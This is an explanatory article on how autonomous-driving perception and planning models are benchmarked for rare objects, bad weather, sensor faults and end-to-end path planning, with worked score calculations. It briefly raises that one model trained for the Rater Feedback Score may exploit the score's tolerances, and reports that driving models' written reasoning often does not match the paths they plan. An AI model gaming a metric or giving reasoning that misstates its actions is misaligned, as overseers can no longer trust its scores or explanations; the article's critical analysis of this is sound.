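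The task with a marked object also skips the hardest step, which is finding the object. Developers now train on these images, too. *AppleVLM* fine-tunes its driving model on CODA-LM, and the objects in CODA are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained this way.

### Lidar on buckets, chairs and stuffed animals

Lidar might be expected to detect rare objects better, because it measures an object's shape whatever its class. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, tested this with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras on one car. They recorded 70 sequences containing anomalies and kept 51 as a test set with secret labels. In two sequences, the car came across the objects by chance, including a bucket on a highway. For the other 68, the team placed objects such as buckets, chairs, surfboards, balls and stuffed animals on quiet roads and drove past at up to 50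 km/h.

The first results were poor. Nekrasov and colleagues adapted anomaly scores from image research to Mask4Former-3D, a lidar network related to Mask2Former. The best method, an ensemble of three networks, had an AP of 6.9% on the validation set and 5.2% on the test set. RbA, which reached 95.1% on the obstacle track's photographs, scored 0.8% on the test set. Random guessing would score about 0.05%, because only about 45 of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan lie on an anomaly. The networks also misclassified some anomalies with high confidence. For example, one labelled a chair on the road as a vehicle.

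Later methods improved on this by training with artificial obstacles. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made them from the road itself. Their software takes a patch of road points, pulls it together and lifts each point by 25 to 75 cm, which leaves a compact lump. The network produces two logits for each known class, one for the class and one against it, and the anomaly score compares the two groups:

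anomaly score = ln(Σ exp(logits against) / Σ exp(logits for))

The toy in the earlier softmax example has logits of 3, 1 and 0 for the classes, and their exponentials sum to 23.8. If its logits against the classes are 2, 2 and 1, their exponentials sum to 17.5 and the score is −0.3. A clear patch of road with logits of 9, 2 and 1 for the classes and 1, 1 and 0 against them scores −7.1, so the toy's higher score distinguishes it from the road. The method reached an AP of 10.7% on the validation set and 10.2% on the test set.

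Five months later, the same group's *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.2% and 61.3%. The new method shapes its artificial bumps with smooth random noise, which makes them more varied. It also multiplies the anomaly score by a learned weight that corrects for the huge differences in how often classes occur, since road and buildings supply most of the points and bicycles very few. Without this weight the validation score was still 58.7%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the training. The test score was six times that of the group's earlier method, and the more than tenfold improvement described in the paper is relative to the ensemble.

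### Objects found and objects missed

An object 10 metres away returns about 25 times as many points as the same object at 50 metres, so nearby objects dominate AP. STU also scores whole objects, counting one as found if the flagged points overlap it by more than 50%. The number of false alarms can be calculated from the published detection rate and F1 score. The table gives results for the test set.

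| Method | AP | Found, per 100 objects | False alarms, per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 1.0% | 26 | about 2,300 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.2% | 17 | about 200 |
| Relative Energy Learning | 10.2% | 34 | about 450 |
| Neural Distribution Prior | 61.3% | 26 | about 40 |

Neural Distribution Prior found no more objects than maximum logit and fewer than its predecessor, but it raised far fewer false alarms. Some of the 74 objects counted as missed may have been detected, but with ragged outlines. The method found 51 of every 100 objects on the validation set, so its detection rate also depends heavily on which sequences are tested.

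Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, criticize STU because its scenes are simple and contain few anomalies. Their method, LIDO, learns only what known classes look like and uses no artificial obstacles. It had an AP of 15.0% on STU's test set, well above the ensemble. They then inserted computer models of objects into scans from three other datasets. The ensemble did better than LIDO on the nuScenes scans, which came from a 32-beam lidar. With one object per scan, the ensemble scored 18.3% and LIDO 6.8%, so a good result on one lidar is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

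### Fifty metres and five points

STU scores only objects within 50 metres of the car that return at least five lidar points. The distance limit exists because SemanticKITTI, the main training set, has no labels beyond 50 metres, although STU's own labels reach 150 metres. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at about 83 km/h needs 50 metres to stop, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would work at motorway speeds.

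For small objects, the five-point rule is stricter than the distance limit. The sensor's 128 beams span 45°, so they are about 0.35° apart, or 31 cm at 50 metres. If the horizontal spacing is the same, a toy 20 cm square returns five points only within about 14 metres. A car travelling at about 40 km/h can stop in that distance. Beyond it, missing the toy completely would usually not lower a method's score.

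The first methods stopped working before the 50-metre limit. The ensemble's AP was 8.5% for points between 10 and 20 metres away, 0.4% between 30 and 40 metres, and 0.03% between 40 and 50. Relative Energy Learning trains on lumps in which every point is at least 25 cm above its original place on the road, so it is uncertain whether the method also works on flatter objects.

### What a second sensor adds

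A few of these studies measured how much a second sensor helps detect rare objects, whereas the public dispute over whether cars need lidar is mostly about crashes.

Li, Chen and colleagues turned their search software for CODA, which combines lidar with camera images, into a detector and ran it on the KITTI scenes, which people had chosen without using the software. At an overlap threshold of 50%, it found 45% of large rare objects and 24% of medium ones. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector that uses only images, found 8% and 7%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sensors, because the search software looks for any obstacle, while Faster R-CNN detects only the classes it was trained on.

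Nekrasov and colleagues ran image methods on STU's front-camera images and scored them on the lidar points within the camera's view. RbA had an AP of 37.1% on those points, compared with 1.6% for its lidar version on the full validation scans. But the image version's FPR95 was 75%, partly because Cityscapes and SemanticKITTI differ on whether things like the backs of traffic signs belong to a known class.

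*ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) provides the most direct measurement by adding all eight cameras to a lidar network based on LIDO. For each occupied patch of ground in the lidar data, the network retrieves matching image features, which can change the lidar features by at most 10%. On STU's validation set, AP rose from 30.0% to 35.7%, and FPR95 fell from 12.9% to 10.6%. Without the 10% limit, AP dropped to 18.4%, so badly controlled fusion can be worse than lidar alone.

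Control experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the camera images of each scene contributed less to the gain than they claim. The same extra layers trained without images raised AP to 33.0%, so the images account for only the remaining 2.7 points. When the finished system received images from a different place on the same drive, it lost only 0.7 points.

Image resolution may be one reason, because *ReinSeg* shrinks each image to 448 pixels across. In a camera with a 60° view, a 20 cm toy at 50 metres is then less than 2 pixels high. *ReinSeg*'s comparison leaves out Neural Distribution Prior, which scored 74.2% on the same validation sequences with lidar alone. On this benchmark, better training has so far raised scores much more than adding eight cameras has.

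## Tests with bad weather, darkness and sensor faults

A car can also miss something its networks usually recognize, such as a pedestrian or another car, because fog, darkness or a faulty sensor has degraded the data. Researchers mostly test for this by artificially degrading ordinary recordings and measuring how much worse a network performs.

### How a corruption benchmark works

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They include snow, rain, fog, strong sunlight, noisy or missing sensor data, motion blur, distorted objects, and misaligned cameras and lidar. The team applied them to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's public driving dataset to produce KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C.

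For camera images, simulated weather is a visual effect added to the picture. For lidar, the simulation follows the physics of light. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, a benchmark of eight lidar corruptions at three severities, give a formula for fog. If an object at distance R returns a pulse of strength p in clear air, in fog it returns

p × exp(−2αR)

where α is how strongly the fog weakens light per metre, and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. When visibility is 100 metres, α is about 0.03. An object 50 metres away then returns 5% of its normal signal, and one 96 metres away returns 0.3%. Fog droplets reflect light too, and if their echo is stronger than the object's, the software moves the point to a false position in the fog. Other corruptions are simpler. To imitate dust or insects on the sensor, *Robo3D* deletes all the points from a few randomly chosen beams.

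Dong and colleagues measure the damage as relative corruption error (RCE), the share of a detector's AP that it loses:

RCE = (AP on clean data − AP on corrupted data) / AP on clean data

BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, has an average precision (AP) of 41.65% on clean nuScenes data and 5.73% in simulated snow. Its relative corruption error (RCE), the share of AP lost, is (41.65 − 5.73) / 41.65, or 86%. The AP of BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, falls from 68.45% to 62.84%, an RCE of 8%.

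A detector can have a low RCE and still be inaccurate. PointPillars, a fast lidar detector, loses less than 1% of its AP in the same snow, but its AP of 27.57% is less than half of BEVFusion's. *Robo3D* therefore uses two measures, the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps and the number of errors it makes compared with a fixed baseline. These can rank models differently. A model that drops from 70% to 35% in fog keeps half its accuracy, while one that drops from 50% to 30% keeps 60%, but the first still makes fewer errors in the fog.

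### Which corruptions do the most harm

The table shows the share of AP that each of three detectors lost on nuScenes-C, calculated from Dong and colleagues' published scores. A dash means the corruption does not apply.

| Corruption | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| Rain | 40% | 5% | 3% |
| Fog | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| Strong sunlight | 0% | 9% | 6% |
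| Random (Gaussian) noise in images | 64% | – | 6% |
| Motion blur in images | 52% | – | 5% |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | – | 65% | 60% |
| Errors in correcting lidar for the car's own motion | – | 81% | 60% |
| Data from one sensor arrive late | – | – | 28% |

Snow, noise and blur do the most harm to the camera detector. Lidar works in most weather but fails when a fault removes or shifts much of the point cloud. BEVFusion can rely on lidar, so it tolerates damaged images well but loses most of its AP when the lidar fails. FUTR3D, another fusion detector, relies more on its cameras. Noisy images harm it more than they harm BEVFusion, but it keeps a little more of its AP when the lidar's motion correction is wrong.

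The zero for sunlight applies to BEVFormer, not to cameras in general. FCOS3D, another camera detector, lost 28%.

On KITTI-C, adding a camera made weather losses worse. The lidar detector PV-RCNN lost 38% of its AP in snow and 6% in fog, while Focals Conv, which combines lidar and camera, lost 60% and 48%. The simulated weather corrupts data from both sensors, so a fusion detector takes in errors from both. Dong and colleagues think detectors did better on nuScenes-C because the original nuScenes data already include some bad weather, such as rain. Kong and colleagues, who also found nuScenes detectors less sensitive to snow, suggest that the sparser 32-beam lidar used in nuScenes trains networks to tolerate local noise. Neither study separates the two explanations, and the advantage of fusion in bad weather may depend on the network's training data.

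The two teams also disagree about whether better training helps. Dong and colleagues tried several ways of altering the training data and found that they hardly improved robustness. Kong and colleagues trained a lidar segmentation network on scenes mixed from different scans, which cut its errors on corrupted data by 14%. They then trained it to give the same answer when random points were missing, and varied the size of the boxes into which it sorts points. All three changes together cut the errors by 17%, but lowered accuracy on clean data by about one percentage point. Both teams' results may be right, because they used different tasks and different alterations.

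### Newer models on damaged images

Snow remains a serious problem for cameras in newer tests. *RESBev* (2026) examined networks that turn camera images into a map of the scene from above, and scored how well the map overlapped the correct one. Simulated snow lowered the score of one network, BEVFormer, by 40% and that of another, SimpleBEV, by 69%. A repair method reduced these losses to 17% and 40%, although it had not been trained on snow.

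*The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition with 143 registered teams. In one of its five tracks, vision-language models answered questions about driving scenes with degraded images. In the final phase, the winning team scored 100% on questions listed under "corruption" but only 53% on multiple-choice questions about perception, and 60% overall. If the "corruption" questions ask what is wrong with the image, as their label suggests, a model can recognise the damage and still misread the scene. The competition does not show how much the damage reduced accuracy. The second-placed team's score on the multiple-choice perception questions rose from 77% in the first phase to 85% in the second, so the two sets of questions probably differed in difficulty.

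*RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measured how corrupted camera and lidar data affect a planned path, and found that models using language were more robust than others. DriveVLM and OpenEMMA were the weaker models in that group. The paper attributes this to their multi-step reasoning, in which an early misreading of a damaged image can lead to a worse decision.

### Simulated weather against real weather

Real recordings avoid the question of whether a simulation is realistic, but they are scarce. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that fewer datasets document fog, snow, glare or reflections from wet roads than document night and rain. Test results on real recordings are also hard to interpret. Dong and colleagues point out that a dataset recorded in snow usually comes from a different city and a different car than the training data, so a drop in accuracy may be due mostly to those differences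 rather than the snow.

Some datasets reduce this problem by recording the same places in different conditions. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) has 4,006 images, split equally between fog, night, rain and snow, and pairs each with a view of the same scene in normal conditions. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses recordings from one five-camera car that drove each of four routes in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and no light. For lidar, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE dataset, which has about 12,000 samples from drives in northern Europe and 1,500 from a fog chamber. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024) describes IDD-AW, an Indian dataset with less orderly traffic, which has 5,000 pairs of colour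 and near-infrared images in rain, fog, snow and low light.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether the networks that perform best in simulated conditions also perform best in real ones. They scored segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on real conditions in ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 simulated corruptions of medium severity. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would mean that the simulated score predicts the real one perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict it.

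| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Networks rank similarly on simulated and real images on average and in snow, but not in fog or at night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The mismatch at night is unsurprising, because the simulated brightness corruption makes images lighter.

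Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that developers can compare networks without photographing real bad weather. That is reasonable for a rough ranking, but not for choosing a network to drive at night. A high correlation is also weak evidence of the size of the loss. If every network lost 10 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would still be perfect. Part of the correlation may arise because better networks do better on any images.

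### Unknown objects in bad weather

Few tests put an unknown object and bad weather in the same image. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a car can encounter both at once. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that *Robo3D* never applies two corruptions together.

Bad weather and an unusual object can be worse together than either is alone, because the weather affects anomaly scores both by hiding the object and by making ordinary things look unfamiliar. *ATTA* (2023) found that earlier anomaly detectors often mistook unfamiliar road surfaces, weather and lighting for unknown objects. Rai and colleagues saw road-obstacle detectors raise even more false alarms in a night-time image from India than in daytime images from the same dataset.

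Suppose that in clear weather a detector's scores for asphalt follow a bell curve centered on 0 and its scores for toys follow one centered on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 catches 84% of toys and wrongly flags 0.13% of asphalt. If rain raises the average score for asphalt to 1 and lowers the average for toys to 3, the same threshold catches 50% of toys and flags 2.3% of asphalt, 17 times as much as before. Raising the threshold to 4 restores the original false alarm rate, but the detector then catches only 16% of toys.

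Testing a network separately on degraded scenes and on unknown objects cannot replace testing it on both together. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for nearly 100 submissions on both tasks, mostly tested in different images. The two scores were uncorrelated (−0.05). One team tried two output stages on the same large network. With Mask2Former, the network scored 92.1 on unknown objects and 49.7 on familiar classes in degraded scenes, compared with 83.4 and 70.0 with a single linear layer. Both versions labelled familiar classes with similar accuracy, but the Mask2Former version scored lower on them because its confidence was a poorer guide to whether its labels were right.

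*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ComsAmy, a combined test made from 468 photographs found online. The photographs show 48 kinds of anomaly, including animals. Of these photographs, 250 show clear weather and 218 show rain, snow, fog, sandstorms or darkness. In the table, RPL is a detector trained on pasted objects, and DiffEEL is the team's own training method, which uses more realistic generated objects.

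| Method | AP, clear | AP, adverse | FPR95, clear | FPR95, adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 32.9% | 19.3% | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| PEBAL | 40.4% | 21.3% | 55.4% | 84.2% |
| RPL | 65.4% | 49.7% | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| Mask2Anomaly with DiffEEL | 72.9% | 52.3% | 31.5% | 54.1% |

Even the best method in the table has to flag more than half of all normal pixels in adverse conditions to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Some of the drop may come from the choice of photographs, since the two groups show different objects in different places. Rain, blizzards and sandstorms reduced performance more than night, frost and fog did. The test may also understate the effect of night, because people tend to publish photographs in which the animal is visible. A deer beyond the reach of the headlamps would rarely appear in such a collection.

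In *ClimaOoD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect with computer-generated images. On their test set of 1,200 images with 93 kinds of object, the average FPR95 of four detectors rose from 7.8% in clear weather to 11.0% in bad weather. AP fell most in tunnels and at night, by 3 to 5 points. The test is probably too easy, because it is unlikely to include objects that fog or darkness had almost hidden. Another network outlined the generated objects to produce the labels, and the team then favoured images with clear labels.

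Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues made the largest set of real recordings for *DriveOSS* (2026). They drove a car with six cameras and a 128-beam lidar past unknown objects in clear and cloudy weather, at night, in rain and in snow. They chose the anomaly threshold on one set of drives and kept it fixed on another. They found large gaps between how well networks label familiar classes and how well they handle unknown objects.

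*DriveOSS* is less suited to measuring the effect of weather itself. Night, rain and snow each have only two test sequences, and 77% of the lidar points on unknown objects in the test set come from clear weather, so an overall score mostly reflects clear conditions. An average clear frame has about 500 such points, compared with about 120 at night and 108 in rain. The training data also include night, rain and snow, so only the objects are new to the network.

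Animals and debris often appear on the road in darkness or bad weather. Deer are most active around dawn and dusk, and storms bring down branches and loosen loads. Rain also shortens the range of the sensors while the wet road lengthens the stopping distance. Yet *DriveOSS* lists six groups of objects, from cardboard boxes to shopping carts, and none includes animals. The animals in *ClimaOoD* are computer-generated, and those in ComsAmy appear in single photographs, without the lidar or video that a car could use to detect them.

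## Tests of complete driving models on rare events

Recent benchmarks score the path that a driving model plans rather than the labels it assigns, because a car can hit a deer that its software labeled correctly, or steer safely around a mattress that its software mislabeled as a box. Scoring the path also makes it possible to test end-to-end models that produce no list of objects. However, a bad path alone does not show whether the model failed to detect an obstacle, misjudged it or planned badly.

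In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from a recorded scene, but no car follows that path. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planned path and generates camera images from the new position, which the model uses to plan again. Suppose a model drifts 20 cm to the left every second. An open-loop test that restarts from the recorded position each second never shows an error above 20 cm. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after five seconds, and its cameras may show a view unlike any in the training data.

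### How Waymo selected its rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is an open-loop benchmark built from Waymo's driving logs. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight, but no lidar. The example scenes on Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page include a deer at night, a flock of birds and a fallen scooter.

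To measure how rare such scenes are, Xu and colleagues searched 6,391,012 miles of recent logs. Software picked out 6,888 miles that met their criteria, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the original distance.

That figure covers eleven categories, including construction zones, cut-ins and difficult junctions, so animals and lost cargo alone must be rarer. The figure may be too low, because the search relied mostly on automatic labels from Waymo's perception software. If that software missed a small object, the search probably missed the scene too. One category, Spotlight, partly avoids this problem because a vision-language model searched the logs for unusual objects.

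The foreign object debris category includes animals, furniture, large boxes, broken glass and metal, as well as flooded or badly damaged roads. It is one of the three largest categories, along with junctions and pedestrians. On-ramp manoeuvres make up only 1.7% of the data, or about 68 segments, so the benchmark is a weak test of how a model handles a closed or congested ramp.

### Scoring a path against human ratings

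The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the path the recorded car drove. It penalises a model for passing a sofa on the left if the recorded car passed on the right, even if both routes were safe. Other measures count collisions with labelled objects, but these are difficult to count for something like a flock of birds.

Xu and colleagues instead had people rate possible paths. For each scene, a prediction model generates up to 64 paths, software narrows them down, and raters choose three. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficient driving, and may deduct more when faults combine. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or higher.

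The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares the model's path with these three at 3 and 5 seconds. For each rated path, the score at a given time is

rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

where d is the sideways error divided by the sideways tolerance, or the lengthwise error divided by the lengthwise tolerance, whichever is larger. From about 40 km/h upwards, the tolerances are:

| Time | Sideways | Along the road |
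|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

They shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 5 km/h. At each of the two times, the model gets the highest of its three scores. The RFS is the average of the two results, or 4 if that average is below 4.

Suppose a model follows a path rated 10 and is within tolerance at 3 seconds, but is 2.7 m too far to one side at 5 seconds. It scores 10 at 3 seconds. At 5 seconds, d is 2.7/1.8 = 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. The average is about 6.6.

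With a floor of 4, the scale effectively runs from 4 to 10. The floor limits the penalty for a path far from the three that raters assess, since such a path may still be safe. But a model that plans to drive straight into a deer also gets 4, so the average score doesn't distinguish an unusual but safe path from a crash.

A path that leads to a crash can also fall within the tolerances. If the best path stops 5 metres before a mattress and the model's path ends 7 metres beyond that point, the car hits the mattress. The model still gets the full rating at 5 seconds because the error is within 7.2 metres.

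*NTR* (2026) describes the score differently, using the rating of the path closest to the model's instead of the highest score across the rated paths. The two descriptions can give different results when a good and a bad path lie close together. If a model exactly follows a path rated 4 and is 1.2 tolerances away from a path rated 10, it scores 4 under *NTR*'s description and 6.3 under Xu and colleagues' description.

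### Scores near 8

According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The table shows selected results on the hidden test set.

| Model | RFS |
|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 |
| UniPlan | 7.78 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 |
| Poutine | 7.99 |
| RAP | 8.04 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with step-by-step guidance | 8.14 |

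The top result comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a vision-language model that also plans a path. The system adds a controller to Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 model. The controller adjusts how strongly guidance affects each step in generating the path.

The top scores are close together, and even substantial changes to a model may affect its score only slightly. When Xu and colleagues gave their baseline model several cameras, its score on an internal test rose from 7.22 to 7.30. Alpamayo 1.5 leads DriveMA-4B by less than that 0.08-point gain.

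Some developers also train their models directly for a high RFS, as Poutine's did. *FROST-Drive* (2026) used similar training, and its model's paths were on average 2.5 metres from the recorded ones at the 3-second measure, compared with 1.2 metres for RAP. *FROST-Drive* presents the larger distance as an expected trade-off for safer paths. It could also mean that the model has learned to exploit the score's tolerances, and the correct explanation cannot be determined from the RFS.

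A model can also score near 8 while failing completely on debris. Waymo weights the eleven categories equally when it averages the RFS, so a model that scored 8.5 in ten categories and the minimum of 4 on every debris scene would still average 8.1. Results by category are therefore more useful than the average for judging how a model handles rare objects. *HERMES* (2026) reports its official results by category, including debris. *FROST-Drive* came third overall but second in Spotlight, the category of specially selected scenes.

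### Whether the model uses the camera images

A model can plan a good path without detecting the hazard. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, extending the car's past motion performs well without any images. Their benchmark may allow a similar shortcut. Raters choose a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond, and the model receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the car is already braking for a deer, the model could plan to keep braking without detecting the deer. Erasing the deer from the images and checking whether the planned path changes would test detection more directly.

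*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) applied related checks to six open vision-language models. It compared their answers with and without an image, changed the weather in the scene, reworded questions and asked where objects were. The models often relied on language patterns, reacted little to changes in the scene and made confident decisions without an image. Some still had competitive accuracy, which can happen when a generic answer such as "slow down" suits most scenes, as it may in CODA-LM.

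Those tests scored answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about planned paths. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that do plan paths. It altered their input images by degrading image quality, removing information and changing the structure of the scene. The models' dependence on the images varied with the type of change and between open-loop and closed-loop tests. A model that appears to use its cameras in one kind of test may therefore rely on them much less in the other.

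### Stated reasoning and planned paths

Many newer models write out their reasoning before planning a path, which might help engineers tell a perception fault from a planning fault. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the planned path matches the written reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-west Germany, 400 of them for testing. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

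Software extracts steering and acceleration from the text, for the first three seconds and for the following two, and compares these four actions with the planned path. The path also receives a separate score, from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. A path that matches no reference and is equally comfortable receives 3.5. Unlike the RFS, this score can therefore be lower for a known crash than for an unfamiliar path.

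| Model | Path score | All four actions match | Stated actions score higher when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% |

Requiring all four actions to match is a strict test. OneVL matched 77% of individual actions but all four in only 39% of scenarios. Still, mismatches are too common for the text to reliably describe what the car is about to do.

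Wagner and colleagues conclude that most models reason well but fail to turn their reasoning into a path. For eight of the ten models they tested, a path computed from the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion scored better than the path the driving model itself produced. The two exceptions, both versions of Alpamayo, were the best planners. The stated actions of the other eight may therefore have scored better as much because those models plan paths poorly as because they reason well.

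The written reasoning also had little influence on the path. Removing it changed the average path score of four driving models by no more than 0.16 points. When Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models produce nonsensical reasoning, the models still produced largely sensible paths. A sentence such as "I will slow down for the closed lane" is therefore weak evidence that the closed lane caused the braking.

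Wagner and colleagues also argue that decision-making, rather than perception, has long been the main bottleneck in rare scenarios. Their results make this plausible for closures and construction zones, which are usually large and visible. The results are weaker evidence for small toys or dark animals, because their scenario types include neither debris nor animals.

### Animals and debris in nuReasoning

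*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes separate categories for animals and for obstacles or debris. Its dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from the robotaxi developer Motional, recorded in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A vision-language model selected candidate clips, and people checked them.

The test includes only clips in which the unusual thing clearly changed how the recorded car drove, for example by making it brake or change lanes. This excludes scenes where a strange object lay harmlessly beside the road. But it would probably also exclude a scene in which the car failed to detect a toy and drove over it without slowing, which is the kind of failure a perception test should include.

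The planning test is open-loop. Its score, from 0 to 100, is

100 × collision × road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded path)

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The collision part falls to 0 if the car is at fault for hitting a moving road user, but only to 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a cone or barrier. The test ignores collisions with objects labelled "other", which might include some of the strangest obstacles.

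Under these rules, a model that collides can score higher than one that stops safely. Suppose the recorded car passes close to a barrier and travels 20 metres. A model that follows almost the same path but clips the barrier can score 50. A model that stops safely after 12 metres gets 0.6 for progress and nothing for similarity, because its path ends 8 metres short of the recorded one. Even with full marks for comfort, it scores 38.

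Huang and colleagues used the dataset to test whether learning to explain a scene improves planning. Their model, nuVLA, scored 65.0 when trained only on paths. Adding explanations of where objects were, why the car acted and what could have gone wrong to the training data raised the score to 73.1. The average gain over three training runs was similar, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

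The gain did not require the model to write explanations while driving. A version that wrote them scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar model that planned directly, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. At 120 km/h, a car travels 57 metres in 1.7 seconds. Together with the results from KITScenes, this suggests that explanations are more useful in training than while driving.

Vision-language models were also poor at locating objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed an object within one metre of its true position in 0.6% of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, never did so before training on the dataset, but managed it in 31.3% of questions afterwards. A model might therefore correctly describe a box in the road but locate it too inaccurately to steer around it.

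Huang and colleagues do not report planning scores by category, so it is unclear how well nuVLA handles animals and debris. The overall score may largely reflect performance in work zones, which make up 42.8% of the training data.

### Closed-loop tests in simulators

Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic simulation of camera images required too many resources. Several closed-loop benchmarks need far fewer because they use CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated scenes. Wagner and colleagues object that CARLA's images differ greatly from real ones, so a model's failure there may be due to the graphics.

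CARLA lets testers change one thing at a time. *Fail2Drive* (2026) placed a mailbox on the centre line, and a planner called PlanT 2.0 swerved widely to avoid it. *Fail2Drive* attributes this to the mailbox standing where traffic cones stand in CARLA's construction scenes. The planner had registered an object, so it must have either misinterpreted it or responded to it wrongly. The benchmark's tools also include flat pictures of a running child and a red traffic light, for checking whether a model mistakes a picture for the real thing.

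*Safe2Drive* (2026) adds work zones, jaywalkers and pedestrians hidden behind vehicles or buildings. Its score accounts for whether the car tried to brake before a collision. This helps distinguish a late response from no response, although a car that never braked might still have detected the pedestrian.

### Training on generated camera views

Developers can try to make rare events more common in training by generating data. Many such events exist only as dashcam videos, while most driving models need video from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates the missing views. It estimates the car's motion and the depth of the scene from the front video, projects what is visible into the other cameras' views, and uses a video generator to fill in the rest. The event in the resulting videos is real, but anything the front camera never recorded is synthetic.

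They trained Nvidia's Alpamayo R1 on this data and tested it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real recordings in 3D and renders them from the car's new position. They simulated each of 53 events twice. The table shows their reported averages for four categories of event.

| Additional training data | AlpaSim score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
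| The same, plus rare events with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same, plus generated views for Nvidia and Waymo rare events | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The random recordings alone account for 0.182 of the 0.214-point gain that Liu and colleagues emphasise (from 0.534 to 0.748), and the rare events with generated views add only 0.032. Generated views did nearly as well as real ones, which is useful because dashcam videos are much easier to collect than recordings from several synchronised cameras.

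Adding the Waymo scenes improved the score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered it for complex junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the datasets. Their Nvidia recordings include 62 examples of police officers or workers directing traffic, and the Waymo recordings include none. Adding more rare events may therefore help only if they resemble the ones the car will meet.

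The differences in collision rate depend on very few events. Although the team simulated 53 events, the percentages and averages in the table are consistent with only 18, or 17 for the original model. If so, the fall from 11.1% to 0% is a difference of two events. Even with no collisions in 18 independent events, the true collision rate could be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level. The four categories are complex junctions, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, so the results do not show whether the extra training helps a car avoid an animal or a toy.

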